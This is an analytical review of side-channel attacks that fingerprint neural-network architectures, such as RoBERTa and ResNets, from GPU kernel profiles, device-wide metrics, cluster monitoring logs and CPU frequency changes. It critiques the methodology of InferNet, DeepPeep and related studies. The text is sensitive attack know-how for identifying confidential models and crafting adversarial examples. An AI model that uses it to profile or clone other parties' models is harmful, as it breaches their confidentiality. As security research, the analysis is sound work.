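RoBERTa is a transformer that converts text into lists of numbers for other programs to use. Anwar and colleagues report that it has about 355 million parameters, which matches the large version. PyTorch's *Source code for torchtext.models.roberta.bundler* defines that version with 24 layers and a width of 1,024, so it represents each token (a word or word fragment) with 1,024 numbers.

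Each layer multiplies these numbers by four weight matrices, as the copy of PyTorch's text library in Debian's *File: modules.py* shows. The first produces 3,072 numbers per token as input for attention, the step that combines information across tokens. The second turns the result of attention back into 1,024 numbers per token. The other two form a small network that expands each token to 4,096 numbers and then reduces it to 1,024 again. The model's 24 layers therefore perform 24 × 4 = 96 such multiplications.

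The T4 profile contains 720 calls to one matrix multiplication kernel, `volta_sgemm_128x64_tn`, and 240 to another, `volta_sgemm_128x128_tn`. That is 72 and 24 calls per inference, or 96 in total. The smaller version of RoBERTa has 12 layers, according to Debian's *File: model.py*, and would make only 48. Attention also multiplies matrices computed from the tokens, without using weight matrices, and these multiplications presumably ran as other kernels outside the published part of the table.

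The split between 72 and 24 suggests that three of the four multiplications in each layer used the first kernel and one used the second. The four matrices require about 3.1, 1.0, 4.2 and 4.2 million multiply-adds per token. If the second kernel handled one of the two largest, its average job was 1.5 times the size of the first kernel's. Its average time was 360.5 microseconds, compared with 236.0 for the first kernel, a ratio of 1.53. This supports the assignment, provided that both kernels work at about the same speed, but it doesn't show which of the two largest matrices the second kernel multiplied.

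The number of copies to the GPU also matches. Each layer stores 12 arrays of weights, so 24 layers have 288. The embeddings (tables that give each token and each position in the text its initial numbers) and their normalisation add four, and the ten inputs bring the total to 302, the same number as in the profile. Both checks assume that the layers didn't change between Debian's copy of the library, version 0.14.1, and version 0.18.0, which Anwar and colleagues used.

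A count of 96 multiplications wouldn't identify RoBERTa to someone who didn't already suspect it. Some programs use three separate matrices to prepare the input for attention, which makes six multiplications per layer, so a 16-layer transformer written that way would also make 96. The attacker needs either the times and the copies or a set of labelled candidate profiles to tell the two apart.

### How variants of one family differ

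Anwar and colleagues use GoogLeNet (also known as InceptionV1) and InceptionV3 to show that profiles can separate variants within a family. Both networks use modules with parallel branches, but they spend their time in different kernels. In GoogLeNet, a Winograd kernel takes 31.87% of GPU time and a matrix multiplication kernel takes 14.43%. In InceptionV3, a fast Fourier transform (FFT) kernel takes 39.36% and a matrix-vector multiplication kernel takes 22.24%.

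They attribute the difference to InceptionV3's use of more specialised and optimised kernels. But the libraries choose kernels partly by layer shape, so the shapes are a better place to look for an explanation. Users in *Inception Block Implementation*, a PyTorch forum discussion, quote a 5×5 convolution from TorchVision's InceptionV3. FFT methods become more worthwhile as filters grow, so larger filters may be one source of the FFT time. TorchVision's GoogLeNet has no 5×5 convolutions because of the bug, so the two profiles may differ more than profiles of the published designs would. The comparison gives only shares of time for InceptionV3, so one cannot match its kernels with its layers as one can for GoogLeNet.

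Most variants are more alike than these two. ResNet101 repeats ResNet50's blocks more often, so an attacker would expect mostly the same kernel names with higher call counts. Wide ResNet50-2, which is in both candidate sets, has the same number of convolutions as ResNet50, but the middle convolution of each block is twice as wide, so the attacker has to rely on times, or on cuDNN choosing other kernels for the wider layers. VGG16 and its version with batch normalisation are easier to tell apart, since only one of them should have a batch-normalisation line.

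### Whether a kernel identifies a layer

Anwar and colleagues base InferNet on the mapping from layers to specific kernels, and on the claim that each architecture produces a unique pattern of calls, times and resource use.

Layers of different shapes can apparently map to the same kernel. GoogLeNet's 37 convolutions of size 1×1 have 30 different shapes, counting input channels, output channels and image size, and range from 64 channels on a 56×56 image to 832 channels on a 7×7 image. On the Quadro, all of them apparently ran as the same kernel. The 19 convolutions of size 3×3 have 18 different shapes and apparently shared the Winograd kernel.

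A weaker claim is that a given shape always leads to the same kernel, even if other shapes also lead to it. This can hold only while the hardware and software stay the same. The T4 profile of GoogLeNet, taken with newer software than the Quadro profile, lists 19 calls per inference to the matrix multiplication kernel `volta_sgemm_32x32_sliced1x4_nn`. GoogLeNet has only one fully connected layer, so at least 18 of these calls must be for convolutions, most likely 1×1. The library evidently used a different kernel for at least some of these layers in the Quadro profile. Because the GPU and the software both differ between the profiles, the comparison doesn't show which one caused the change.

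PyTorch's optional benchmark mode can add further variation. In this mode, cuDNN tries several methods the first time it runs a new shape and keeps the fastest. When two methods are almost equally fast, the choice may differ between runs. The totals also include the trial launches, so they would no longer divide evenly by ten.

The T4 profile also gives a reason not to infer layer types from kernel names. Anwar and colleagues write that kernels named `volta_sgemm_AxB_tn` can indicate fully connected layers and their relative sizes. GoogLeNet's matrix kernel ends in `_nn`, so it isn't a direct counterexample, but the endings only indicate whether the routine reads its matrices transposed, which depends on how the framework stores them. Anwar and colleagues themselves seem to treat the GoogLeNet kernel as convolutional, since their figure of 46.3% for GoogLeNet's convolution kernels is exactly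 the Winograd share plus this kernel's share.

The numbers in a kernel name are also a poor guide to layer sizes. In `volta_sgemm_128x64_tn`, they most likely give the size of the tile the routine works on. RoBERTa's weight matrices are at least 1,024 numbers wide, and three matrices of different shapes appear to share this kernel. Anwar and colleagues also write that `splitKreduce` kernels provide information about the number and size of filters in a convolution, but the numbers in those names are fixed when NVIDIA compiles the library, so they only distinguish between a limited selection of prepared versions. Tile size still gives a hint about layer size, because libraries tend to choose large tiles for large matrices, but many layer sizes fit the same tile.

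A single layer can also launch several kernels. For example, an FFT convolution transforms its input and filters, multiplies them and transforms the result back. Someone who adds up kernel calls without knowing the convolution method would count too many layers.

InferNet can work even though many layers share a kernel, because its classifier compares whole profiles and doesn't need to identify individual layers. Two networks that use the same kernels can still differ in how often they call each one and how long the calls take. Whether a network's profile is unique depends on which other networks the attacker has to consider, so experiments on a candidate set can't show that it is unique among all possible architectures.

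### Different networks with nearly the same profile

The summary discards the order of the kernels, so networks that use the same layers in different places are likely to be confused with each other. Suppose a developer moves one block of ResNet50 from the third stage to the second. The new network has the same number of convolutions of each size, and they need the same number of multiply-adds because blocks at different stages do equal amounts of convolution work. The profile would change only if cuDNN chose different kernels for the moved block or if the times shifted noticeably. The times would probably shift only slightly, because batch normalisation handles twice as many numbers in the earlier stage. Neither candidate set contains a ResNet altered in this way.

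A difference in the number of inputs can hide a difference in depth. A 12-layer transformer that processes twenty inputs launches as many large matrix multiplications as a 24-layer transformer of the same width that processes ten, and their averages would also match. The number of memory copies would still differ, because a program normally loads its weights once and the shallower network has about half as many arrays. An attacker who controls the number of inputs can avoid the problem.

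RoBERTa and XLM-R, a multilingual model built on the same design, are a harder case, and Anwar and colleagues included both. In PyTorch's text library, the two models have the same number of layers, the same width and the same attention settings at each size, base and large. They differ only in vocabulary, which has 50,265 entries for RoBERTa and 250,002 for XLM-R. A larger vocabulary means a larger embedding table, but the network still looks up one row per token, so the two networks should launch the same kernels for inputs of the same length.

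The memory copies distinguish RoBERTa-large from XLM-R-large. RoBERTa-large's embedding table takes up about 206 megabytes, and the longest copy in its profile lasted 42.87 milliseconds. XLM-R-large's table is about five times as big, so copying it at the same speed would take about 213 milliseconds.

It is therefore surprising that InferNet's classifiers lost so little accuracy without the copies. These four networks were among the 60 PyTorch candidates, so a classifier that could only guess within each pair would misidentify about half of their profiles, or 3% of the test set. Yet when Anwar and colleagues removed the memory entries from the kernel data, accuracy fell by at most 1% for every classifier except AdaBoost, which performed poorly throughout. The remaining entries must have separated most of the RoBERTa profiles from the XLM-R profiles, although the model settings give no obvious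 reason for a difference. The inputs may have had different lengths, or the times may have reflected the state of the GPU, such as its temperature, while Anwar and colleagues were profiling each network. In the second case, the classifier would have learned something about the profiling session that wouldn't help it recognise the same network on another day.

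## Training and testing an architecture classifier

A classifier can be accurate because it has learned the conditions of a profiling session rather than the architectures. To tell whether this happened, readers need to know how the researchers collected and split their profiles. Anwar and colleagues describe their procedure in enough detail to check each step. Most of it follows the procedure O'Brien Weiss and colleagues used in 2023 with 36 image networks.

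### Collecting the profiles

InferNet's candidate set has 90 entries, each an architecture in a particular framework. There are 56 image networks and 4 language models in PyTorch, and 24 image networks and 6 language models in TensorFlow. ResNet50, for example, counts twice. All the TensorFlow image networks except InceptionResNetV2 are also on the PyTorch list, so InferNet can tell apart at most 67 different architectures. Counting the shared networks twice is still reasonable, because the two frameworks launch largely different kernels and an attacker needs a profile of each version.

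Anwar and colleagues collected 20 profiles of each entry on each of two GPUs, or 3,600 in total. For each profile, they ran the ten all-zero inputs one at a time rather than in a batch (a group of inputs the network processes together), because an attacker wouldn't know the victim's batch size. This reason is weak because the victim may still use batches of more than one input. cuDNN may choose other kernels for larger batches, so the victim's profile could be unlike any of the candidates'.

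The zero inputs matter less, at least for image networks, whose layers normally do the same multiplications regardless of pixel values. For text, input length strongly affects the amount of work, so the attacker would have to use the same length for the candidates and the victim. The number of inferences also has to match. An attacker who holds the executable can usually control both.

### Turning a profile into a row of numbers

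The classifier takes each profile as a row, and all rows must have the same columns. Each column, or feature, holds one figure from the profile, such as the total time spent in a given kernel. The PyTorch profiles have 849 features: 447 for kernels and memory copies, 375 for API calls and 27 for system readings. Many cells are empty because most networks launch only some of the kernels.

To deal with the gaps, Anwar and colleagues first add indicator columns, which contain 1 if a line is present in the profile and 0 if it is absent. They then fill each empty cell with the mean of its column. Suppose a kernel takes 170 milliseconds in one network and 30 in another, and never runs in a third. The third network gets a value of 100 milliseconds, although its true total is zero. The indicator still records that the kernel was absent, so the invented value does little harm unless a later step removes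 the indicator and keeps the time.

According to the paper, the mean comes from the whole dataset, including the profiles that later stand in for victims. A clean test would compute it from the training profiles alone, though the difference is probably tiny here. The fixed list of columns is a more serious problem because it has no column for a kernel that a victim launches but no candidate launched. The classifier therefore never receives what may be the clearest sign that the victim isn't in the candidate set.

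The features are then scaled. O'Brien Weiss and colleagues note that they range from hundredths (the longest run of a kernel, in milliseconds) to around 100,000 (peak power, in milliwatts). Without scaling, power would far outweigh the other features in a classifier that measures distances between profiles. Anwar and colleagues subtract each feature's mean, divide by its standard deviation, and then rescale the result to run from 0 to 1. The last step makes the first two redundant, because rescaling to a fixed range gives the same result with or without them. Rescaling this way also lets a single extreme network set the range. If one language model spends a hundred times longer in a kernel than any image network does, all the image networks end up between 0 and 0.01 on that feature.

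Some experiments also use recursive feature elimination to reduce the number of features. This method trains a classifier on all the features, drops those that contributed least to its decisions, and repeats until only a few remain. It's a standard way to reduce overfitting, in which a classifier learns patterns in its training data that don't hold for new data. But it keeps the features that best separate the profiles it's given, whether or not those differences come from the architecture.

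The test data can also influence the choice of features. O'Brien Weiss and colleagues restricted the ranking to kernels that don't manage memory, partly because accuracy with these kernels had been high on both the training and test profiles. They then used the same test profiles to measure how well the reduced feature sets worked.

### The main test on 60 networks

Anwar and colleagues ran their main test on the 60 PyTorch entries, using profiles from the Tesla T4. They trained on 75% of the profiles and tested on the other 25%, and made sure every network appeared in both sets. Each network had 20 profiles, which gives 15 for training and 5 for testing, or 900 and 300 overall.

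They trained seven classifiers from scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, mostly with its default settings. These are the top-1 accuracies on the test profiles, in per cent:

| Classifier | How it decides | All features | Kernels only | API calls only | System readings only | Indicators only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | Vote among many decision trees | 100 | 100 | 100 | 61.3 | 52.4 |
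| Naive Bayes | Combines one probability per feature | 99.7 | 99.8 | 99.6 | 43.6 | 52.0 |
| Neural network | Learned layers of weighted sums | 99.1 | 99.9 | 84.3 | 58.7 | 52.3 |
| Logistic regression | One weighted sum per candidate | 99.1 | 99.4 | 83.4 | 31.5 | 52.8 |
| Nearest centroid | Closest average profile | 97.8 | 98.5 | 71.2 | 32.8 | 57.4 |
| K nearest neighbours | Vote among the most similar profiles | 96.0 | 98.8 | 66.4 | 47.3 | 55.5 |
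| AdaBoost | Weighted vote among very simple trees | 41.8 | 48.6 | 20.8 | 4.0 | 12.3 |

Random guessing would be right 1.7% of the time. AdaBoost probably does badly because scikit-learn by default builds it from trees with only one split each, which are poorly suited to choosing among 60 classes.

Anwar and colleagues write that training only on API calls or only on system readings significantly reduces accuracy. With API calls alone, this is true of most of the classifiers, but the best two still score 100% (random forest) and 99.6% (naive Bayes). One likely reason for the difference is that API times include long and irregular waits, while the call counts depend on the program. Ten inferences on the T4 made 2,370 kernel launch requests with GoogLeNet and 3,250 with RoBERTa. A random forest can rely on these counts and ignore the noisy times, whereas K nearest neighbours gives every feature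 the same weight. An operator who hid the kernel names but left the API summary readable would therefore have no protection from the random forest in this test.

The indicators alone identify 52.4% of the profiles. Repeated runs of a network should produce the same list of lines, so a classifier using only the indicators cannot distinguish networks with identical lists and can be right about only one network in each such group. If the lists are constant across runs, this accuracy means that the 60 networks have about 31 different lists. O'Brien Weiss and colleagues report that in the 2023 experiment, the right answer was among the classifier's first five guesses more than 90% of the time with indicators alone.

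On system readings, the random forest clearly overfits, scoring 100% on its training profiles but 61.3% on the test profiles. K nearest neighbours drops from 100% to 47.3%.

Anwar and colleagues report 49 test accuracies in this experiment (seven classifiers on seven selections of features), and every one is within two percentage points of the corresponding figure from 2023. This similarity is odd because the earlier figures came from 36 networks instead of 60, on a different GPU and with an older version of PyTorch. The random forest's accuracy on system readings rose slightly, from 60.0% to 61.3%, although one would expect at least the weaker feature sets to do worse with more networks to tell apart. They don't explain the agreement, and a replication by another group would be valuable.

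The paper's headline result is 100% accuracy on 90 candidates, but this test covers only 60 of them. A later test adds TensorFlow profiles, but according to the paper these come from the 24 image networks. None of the reported accuracies clearly covers the six TensorFlow language models, including BERT, GPT-2 and Gemma.

### Identifying a network from three numbers

The three highest-ranked features were the total time in the matrix kernel `volta_sgemm_128x64_tn`, its average time per call, and the total time in `splitKreduce`. The random forest, naive Bayes, nearest centroid and K nearest neighbours classifiers still reached about 100% accuracy with only these three features. The neural network needed 17 features to reach its best accuracy, and logistic regression needed 22.

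The first two features together contain the number of calls. For RoBERTa, the total is 169.89 milliseconds and the average is 235.96 microseconds:

169,890 µs ÷ 235.96 µs = 720 calls, or 72 per inference.

The classifier therefore has access to how often the network uses this kernel and how long a typical call takes. In a transformer, these reflect the number of layers and their width.

For networks that never launch this kernel, the pipeline fills in the mean for both of its features, so these networks can differ only in their `splitKreduce` time. Two networks that launch neither kernel have the same three numbers, and no classifier can distinguish them. An accuracy of exactly 100% would therefore require that at most one candidate lacks both kernels. Anwar and colleagues don't list which candidates launch which kernels. The two versions of SqueezeNet are the obvious ones to check, because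 they have no fully connected layers, and RoBERTa appears to use the first kernel in its fully connected layers.

Architectures that launch the kernel might also be hard to tell apart. Seven of the candidates (ResNet50, ResNet101, ResNet152, two ResNeXts and two Wide ResNets) end in a fully connected layer of the same size. If they use the kernel only for that layer, their first two numbers would be almost equal, and the classifier would have to use the third to tell them apart.

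A single number can identify an architecture if it varies little enough between runs. For example, if repeated runs of ResNet50 differ by less than the gap between ResNet50 and ResNet101, a classifier can tell the two apart by looking up the closest match. Its accuracy then depends on small timing differences, which another driver or a busier machine could change.

O'Brien Weiss and colleagues also got 100% from three features, but different ones: the total time in a kernel that compares numbers, the average time per call of a batch-normalisation kernel, and the total time in a convolution kernel. Seven of their 36 networks (AlexNet, both SqueezeNets and the four plain VGGs) have no batch normalisation, so they would all share one filled-in value for the second feature. The top three features changed completely between the two papers, which suggests that they depend on the set of candidates,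 the GPU and the software. An attacker therefore can't expect the top three from either paper to work elsewhere.

Anwar and colleagues argue that the top features reflect layer structure, and that feature selection removes noise from the environment rather than finding arbitrary correlations. This is plausible for the matrix kernel, but less so for the fifth-ranked feature, which is the shortest time taken by `cudaDeviceGetAttribute`, an API call that queries a property of the GPU. The ranking is meant to contain only GPU kernels, and this call isn't one. Its duration has no obvious connection with a network's layers and could easily depend on the computer or the session. Its high rank is a reason to doubt that the selection removed everything unrelated to the architecture.

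### DeepPeep's hand-written rules

Using a few kernel totals to identify a network is an older idea. Jha, Mittal and colleagues (2020), in *DeepPeep*, studied 15 compact image networks, which are designs that save computation or memory. They ran them in Caffe, an older framework, on two NVIDIA GPUs, and wrote rules by hand instead of training a classifier. The rules use the shares of three cuBLAS kernels in a profile, two of which multiply a matrix by a vector (Gemv2T and Gemv2N) and one of which multiplies two matrices (Gemmk1). The shares, in per cent, come from one forward and one backward pass, the two halves of a training step:

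| Network | Gemv2T | Gemv2N | Gemmk1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V1 | 59.23 | 30.55 | 0.63 |
| ShuffleNet-V1 | 45.37 | 29.50 | 4.39 |
| DenseNet-121 | 18.19 | 3.66 | 7.32 |
| SE-BN-Inception | 5.75 | 0.03 | 3.35 |
| Inception-V2 | 5.12 | 0.03 | 3.69 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| SqueezeNet-V1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SqueezeNet-V1.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The rules first identify the family. A very high share for the two matrix-vector kernels indicates depthwise convolution, in which each filter works on only one channel, so the victim must be a MobileNet or a ShuffleNet. It is a MobileNet if its throughput stays flat as the batch grows, and a ShuffleNet if throughput rises before levelling off. If the combined share of all three kernels is below 1%, the victim is GoogLeNet or a SqueezeNet.

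To find the variant, the attacker compares the victim with a reference network from the same family. Kernel shares aren't always enough to tell variants apart. The two SqueezeNets, for example, both have zeros in all three columns, so Jha and colleagues separate them by energy use and memory.

Anwar and colleagues list DeepPeep, the attack by Jha and colleagues, with 100% accuracy on 15 candidates. This is wrong, because Jha and colleagues state that the attack can't distinguish Inception-V2 from SE-BN-Inception. It would get at most 14 of the 15 right, even if all its other rules worked perfectly. Jha and colleagues also report no accuracy on new measurements. They derived the rules from the same 15 networks the attack is meant to identify, so the paper shows that the networks differ but not how often the attack would succeed.

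DeepPeep uses aggregate data, although the InferNet paper classes it as an attack that doesn't. Kernel shares are aggregates, and although Jha and colleagues sampled power over time, their rules use the average after the readings had settled. DeepPeep differs from EZClone and InferNet in how much the attacker must observe. A DeepPeep attacker has to observe the victim during both training and inference, at several batch sizes. EZClone and InferNet need only one profile of ten inferences, which is a considerable practical advance.

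Jha and colleagues considered machine learning but rejected it, partly because 15 networks seemed too few to learn from. The later papers avoid this problem by treating each network as its own class and looking up the closest match. The classifier can then name the exact network without needing to learn what a depthwise convolution looks like in general. Hand-written rules could in principle recognise a familiar building block in an unfamiliar network. Jha and colleagues expect their rules to work on any network that stacks a repeated block, but they didn't test this on a network outside the 15.

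### The cost of an attack

Anwar and colleagues report that one profile takes about 45 to 120 seconds and that collecting the full training dataset took more than 20 hours. The attacker has to collect this dataset only once. By the paper's figures, profiling a victim and classifying the result then takes less than a minute only for the quicker networks.

They also found that, with 25 kernel features, five of the seven classifiers were as accurate with a single profile per candidate as with the full set. They say this cuts preparation to under 30 minutes, but 60 profiles at 45 to 120 seconds each take between 45 minutes and two hours. The 30-minute figure fits the 2023 experiment, where 36 networks at 45 seconds each take 27 minutes. Either way, the attack takes little time to prepare, and adding a candidate takes only a minute or two.

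### Near-identical test profiles

One profile is enough because repeated runs of the same network are almost identical, as Anwar and colleagues point out. This also weakens their main test, because the test profiles are close copies of the training profiles, from the same GPU and the same software. A classifier can score 100% on them by matching each one to the most similar training profile.

The number of test profiles makes the result look more certain than it is. If *n* independent trials produce no errors, the true error rate is below roughly 3/*n* with 95% confidence. That limit would be 1% for 300 independent profiles, but five near-copies of one network count for little more than a single trial, so the limit is closer to the 5% given by 60 trials. It applies only to new runs on the same set-up.

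A random split also hides any effect of the profiling session. If someone profiles all 20 runs of ResNet50 in the morning and all 20 of VGG16 in the afternoon, the classifier can reliably identify the network from a difference in temperature or background activity. The split puts profiles from both sessions into the training and test sets, so the same difference identifies the network in the test set. Anwar and colleagues don't say in what order they collected the profiles.

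The random forest again scored 100% on separately collected profiles of networks retrained on different images, which is evidence that the kernel features contain more than session effects. But its accuracy fell below 50% when the training and test profiles came from different GPUs, so much of what it learned was specific to the set-up.

In a stronger test, the researchers would profile the candidates in random order on one day, restart the machine, and profile the victims on another day, preferably on a different computer with the same model of GPU. They would compute the means, scales and feature ranking from only the first day's data.

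The conditions under which a classifier should be tested depend on the attacker. Someone who runs the victim's executable on their own idle GPU can reproduce the conditions of the experiment, with single inputs and nothing else running. In 2023, O'Brien Weiss and colleagues made sure that no other process was using the GPU. If the attacker profiles a model while it serves real requests, the test should include batches, inputs of different lengths, an unknown number of inferences and other programs on the same GPU. Two of InferNet's top three features are total times, which would grow with every request.

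### Victims outside the candidate set

Even a perfect test of this kind would still be closed-world. Both papers write the classifier's answer as an expectation, but architecture names can't be averaged. What the classifier actually does is choose the most probable candidate,

f̂ = argmax P(f | H), over all f in C,

where H is the profile and C the candidate set.

O'Brien Weiss and colleagues state that they assume the victim is in C. They argue that companies have an incentive to use published state-of-the-art architectures because these are the best available. This argument is reasonable for a small firm that needs an image classifier, but less convincing for companies that design their own networks and for language models generally, which make up only 10 of InferNet's 90 entries.

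If a fraction *u* of victim models have architectures outside the candidate set, a classifier that correctly identifies all the others has an overall accuracy of 1 − *u*. If 30% are outside the set, its accuracy is 70%, and the attacker can't tell from the predicted name alone which answers are wrong.

A classifier can handle architectures outside its candidate set by outputting "unknown" when the victim's profile is too far from every training profile or contains kernels that no candidate launched. In a random forest, the share of trees that vote for the winner is a less reliable signal, because each tree assigns every profile to some candidate, and the trees can agree even when the victim's architecture was not in the training set. A stricter threshold accepts fewer unknown architectures but rejects more known ones, so a useful report would give both error rates.

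Anwar and colleagues could run a first version of this test without collecting new profiles. They would remove one architecture at a time from the training data, including its counterpart in the other framework, and present its profiles as the victim's. Leaving out whole families would then show how the classifier responds to more unusual designs. They would need to set the threshold using different networks from those in the final test, because otherwise it would be tuned to the same unfamiliar networks it has to reject.

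## What coarse system metrics reveal without kernel names

An ordinary app on a robot's onboard computer can't trace kernels, and a tenant on a shared GPU can't trace another tenant's kernels. Both can often read device-wide metrics such as memory use, load, clock speed, power and temperature. These metrics don't include kernel names or call counts, and every program on the device affects them. An observer can still use them to identify a network, but so far only from a shorter list of candidates than InferNet's, and sometimes only the network's family.

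### Memory and load on a Jetson Nano

*DNN Model Architecture Fingerprinting Attack on CPU-GPU Edge Devices* (Patwari, Hafiz and colleagues, 2022) is the fullest study of such an observer. The target is an image network on the victim's Jetson Nano, a small NVIDIA computer with a four-core processor, a GPU and 4 gigabytes of memory. The attacker runs tegrastats without root access, through a remote login or a malicious app on the device, and collects training data on their own Jetson Nano. They assume that the victim's device runs one network at a time, with nothing else in the background, and that this network belongs to a known family.

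Each test program loads image data, loads a pretrained network, and classifies the input. Patwari and colleagues recorded 400 runs for each of eight network families (VGG, ResNet, SqueezeNet, DenseNet, ShuffleNet, Inception, MobileNet and AlexNet). They used 80% of the resulting 3,200 traces for training and 20% for testing. They set tegrastats to sample every millisecond, but the samples came about 1.6 milliseconds apart.

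From each sample they kept the total memory in use, the GPU load and the load on each processor core. They left out temperature because a device that has just run one network is still warm when the next one starts. They also left out clock speeds, which they had locked at the maximum.

The runs differ in length, so the classifier uses only a window from the middle of each. With a 1.5-second window, it misclassified most ResNets as DenseNets. Accuracy levelled off at seven to eight seconds, and Patwari and colleagues chose eight, or roughly 5,000 samples. They rescaled each reading to a 0–1 range within its own trace. The classifier is a time-series forest, which computes simple statistics such as the average and slope over many random intervals of the window. Its decision trees then vote on the family.

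| Readings used | Family accuracy |
|---|---|
| Memory, GPU load and CPU load | 99% |
| Memory only | 98.3% |
| GPU load only | 94.2% |
| CPU load only | 89.2% |

Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Every combination that included memory scored between 98% and 99%.

These results cover only 12 networks, and five of the eight families have a single member, so the classifier only had to recognise one network for each. The test traces are also near-copies of the training traces, as in InferNet's main test. Accuracy was lower for variants missing from the training data, for retrained networks and when another program was running.

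### Why memory may matter less on a server

On a Jetson, the CPU and GPU share one main memory, so the total that tegrastats prints still includes a network's weights after a program moves them to the GPU. A server GPU has its own memory. The server's main-memory figure would include the weights only while the program prepares them, and after that an observer would need a separate reading of the GPU's memory.

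Patwari and colleagues also cite earlier work in which a network's memory use grew in proportion to its number of weights. That relationship can't be the main reason for the 98.3%, because their rescaling removes the absolute amount of memory. Whether a network adds 200 megabytes or 600, its rescaled curve ranges from 0 to 1. The classifier has to rely on when memory rises, how steeply and in how many steps.

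Much of that shape probably comes from loading the network, since each trace covers the program's whole run and a single classification should take far less than eight seconds. A deployed server typically loads its model once and then answers requests for hours or days, so an observer who arrives later would miss the loading. Some serving software also reserves a large block of GPU memory, which would flatten the curve. The 94.2% from GPU load is therefore a somewhat better guide to what might leak from a server, but Patwari and colleagues recorded those traces during loading too.

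### Adversarial examples from the right family

Patwari and colleagues also tested whether knowing the family helps an attacker create adversarial examples. Their victim was a DenseNet121 retrained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They generated the examples on groups of substitute networks with DeepFool, a method that searches for a very small change that alters a network's answer. Each group supplied 6,000 images, divided evenly among its members. The table gives DenseNet121's accuracy on the images before and after the changes, for five of their eight groups:

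| Substitute networks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, 101 and 152 | 84.14% | 61.02% |
| MobileNet and MobileNetV2 | 83.43% | 59.46% |
| VGG16 and VGG19 | 82.73% | 51.07% |
| ResNet152, MobileNetV2 and DenseNet201 | 83.07% | 52.02% |
| DenseNet121, 169 and 201 | 83.13% | 28.23% |

Adversarial examples from the right family cut the victim's accuracy to 28%, compared with 51% for the most effective wrong family. But a third of the right family's examples came from DenseNet121, the victim's exact architecture. An attacker who knows only the family might not choose that architecture.

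The mixed group in the fourth row allows a rough correction, because its only DenseNet is a different variant from the victim. If ResNet152 and MobileNetV2 worked as well as their families did on average, the accuracy on DenseNet201's examples must have been

3 × 52.02 − 61.02 − 59.46 ≈ 36%.

This is still well below 51%, so knowing the family seems to help even without the exact variant, at least against this one victim. An attacker who can send queries could do as well without a side channel by trying a batch of examples from each family and keeping whichever works best, so fingerprinting is most useful when queries are limited or monitored.

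### Ordered readings and averaged readings

InferNet's random forest reached only 61.3% with system readings alone. One likely reason is that nvprof reduces each reading to an average, a minimum and a maximum. A program that loads the GPU heavily for two seconds and then lightly for six produces the same three figures as one that runs the light phase first. The Jetson readings are just as coarse, but the traces keep them in order, so the classifier can use the sequence of phases in a run.

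The two experiments also differ in other ways. InferNet chose among 60 networks, while the Jetson classifier chose among eight families. InferNet's readings also lacked the memory and load figures that worked on the Jetson. A direct comparison would average each Jetson trace over its window and retrain the classifier, but nobody has published one.

Results from a data centre suggest that a classifier does not need the order of the readings if it has enough information about how they vary. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, released labelled monitoring data from 3,430 jobs on a cluster with NVIDIA V100 GPUs. Each job trained a neural network from one of 26 classes, including three VGGs, six ResNets and nine versions of U-Net, a network that labels each pixel of an image. The logs contain seven readings per GPU: GPU use, memory activity,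 free memory, used memory, two temperatures and power. Tang and colleagues extracted windows of about 60 seconds, each with 540 samples.

A window is then a matrix M with 540 rows, one per sample, and seven columns. For their best classifier, Tang and colleagues standardised the readings and replaced the window with

MᵀM,

a 7×7 matrix with 28 different entries. Each entry describes how strongly one reading varied or how closely two readings moved together. Every entry is a sum over the 540 samples, so shuffling the rows of M wouldn't change it. A random forest trained on these 28 numbers identified 93.02% of windows from the middle of a job. An LSTM, a network that processes the samples in sequence, reached 92.09%.

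Order therefore brought no gain in this test, but the 28 numbers include more than averages. They also record how the readings vary together. Training repeats the same step thousands of times, so it may matter little where in the job a window falls. The order of phases is probably more useful in the Jetson traces, where a program loads a network once and runs it. On the cluster, windows from the first minute of a job gave the worst results, at best 83.17%. Tang and colleagues suggest this is because loading and preparing data look similar whichever network follows.

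The 93.02% may overstate how well the classifier works on new jobs. Many jobs used several GPUs, and each GPU has its own trace with the same label, so 3,430 jobs produced more than 17,000 traces. Tang and colleagues don't say whether they kept all of a job's traces on the same side of the split. If they didn't, the classifier could have matched a test trace to a training trace from another GPU on the same job.

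### Who keeps such logs

Data-centre operators have ordinary reasons to identify jobs. *Developing a Series of AI Challenges* (2022), which describes the wider programme behind the Supercloud data, lists saving energy, improving scheduling and finding policy violations. Routine monitoring has also become detailed. For example, the academic AI cluster in *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (2026) records GPU power, activity and clock speeds every second and matches them with the scheduler's job records.

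Most 2026 work on these logs doesn't try to identify architectures. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, separated training from other jobs with 98.2% accuracy on nine GPU models, using nine readings taken once a second. *Minos* (2026) groups jobs by how often their power reaches different levels, which also ignores the order of the readings. According to *Grid-Oriented Probabilistic Load Forecasting for AI Data Centers* (2026), changes in the number of GPUs in use explain only 31% of the variance in the Supercloud cluster's five-minute power changes. The rest comes from changes within running jobs, so a job's power record contains much more than its start and end.

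Anyone who runs a confidential model on a shared cluster therefore needs the monitoring logs to be protected too. Removing user names from the logs before sharing them doesn't remove the patterns that identified the Supercloud networks.

### Processor frequency

Clock speed can also leak information when the operating system adjusts it to the workload. On Linux, a component called a governor raises the processor's frequency when it is busy and lowers it when it is idle. *Enabling DVFS Side-Channel Attacks for Neural Network Fingerprinting in Edge Inference Services* (Malan, Peluso and colleagues, 2023) uses these frequency changes to identify networks on a Raspberry Pi 4 and a Jetson TX2. The networks ran on each device's CPU, so the results don't directly apply to GPU clocks.

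Malan and colleagues assume an attacker who can query the network and has malware on the device that reads the frequency without root access. If the attacker sends queries without a break, every network soon pushes the frequency to its maximum and the traces overlap. They therefore waited a fixed time between each answer and the next query, and queried for ten seconds with each of four pause lengths: 5, 20, 50 and 100 milliseconds.

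When there is a pause between images, a slower network keeps the processor busy for a larger share of the time. At full speed on the TX2, the smallest MobileNet takes 3.57 milliseconds per image and the largest EfficientNet takes 89.04. With 20-millisecond pauses, the processor is busy about 15% of the time with the MobileNet and about 82% with the EfficientNet, so the governor chooses different frequencies.

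The attack picked the right network from 12 candidates with an average accuracy of 98.7% on the Raspberry Pi and 92.4% on the TX2. These averages cover several governors, and Malan and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each. The lowest accuracy was 83.5%, on the TX2 with a governor that updates the frequency only every 300 milliseconds.

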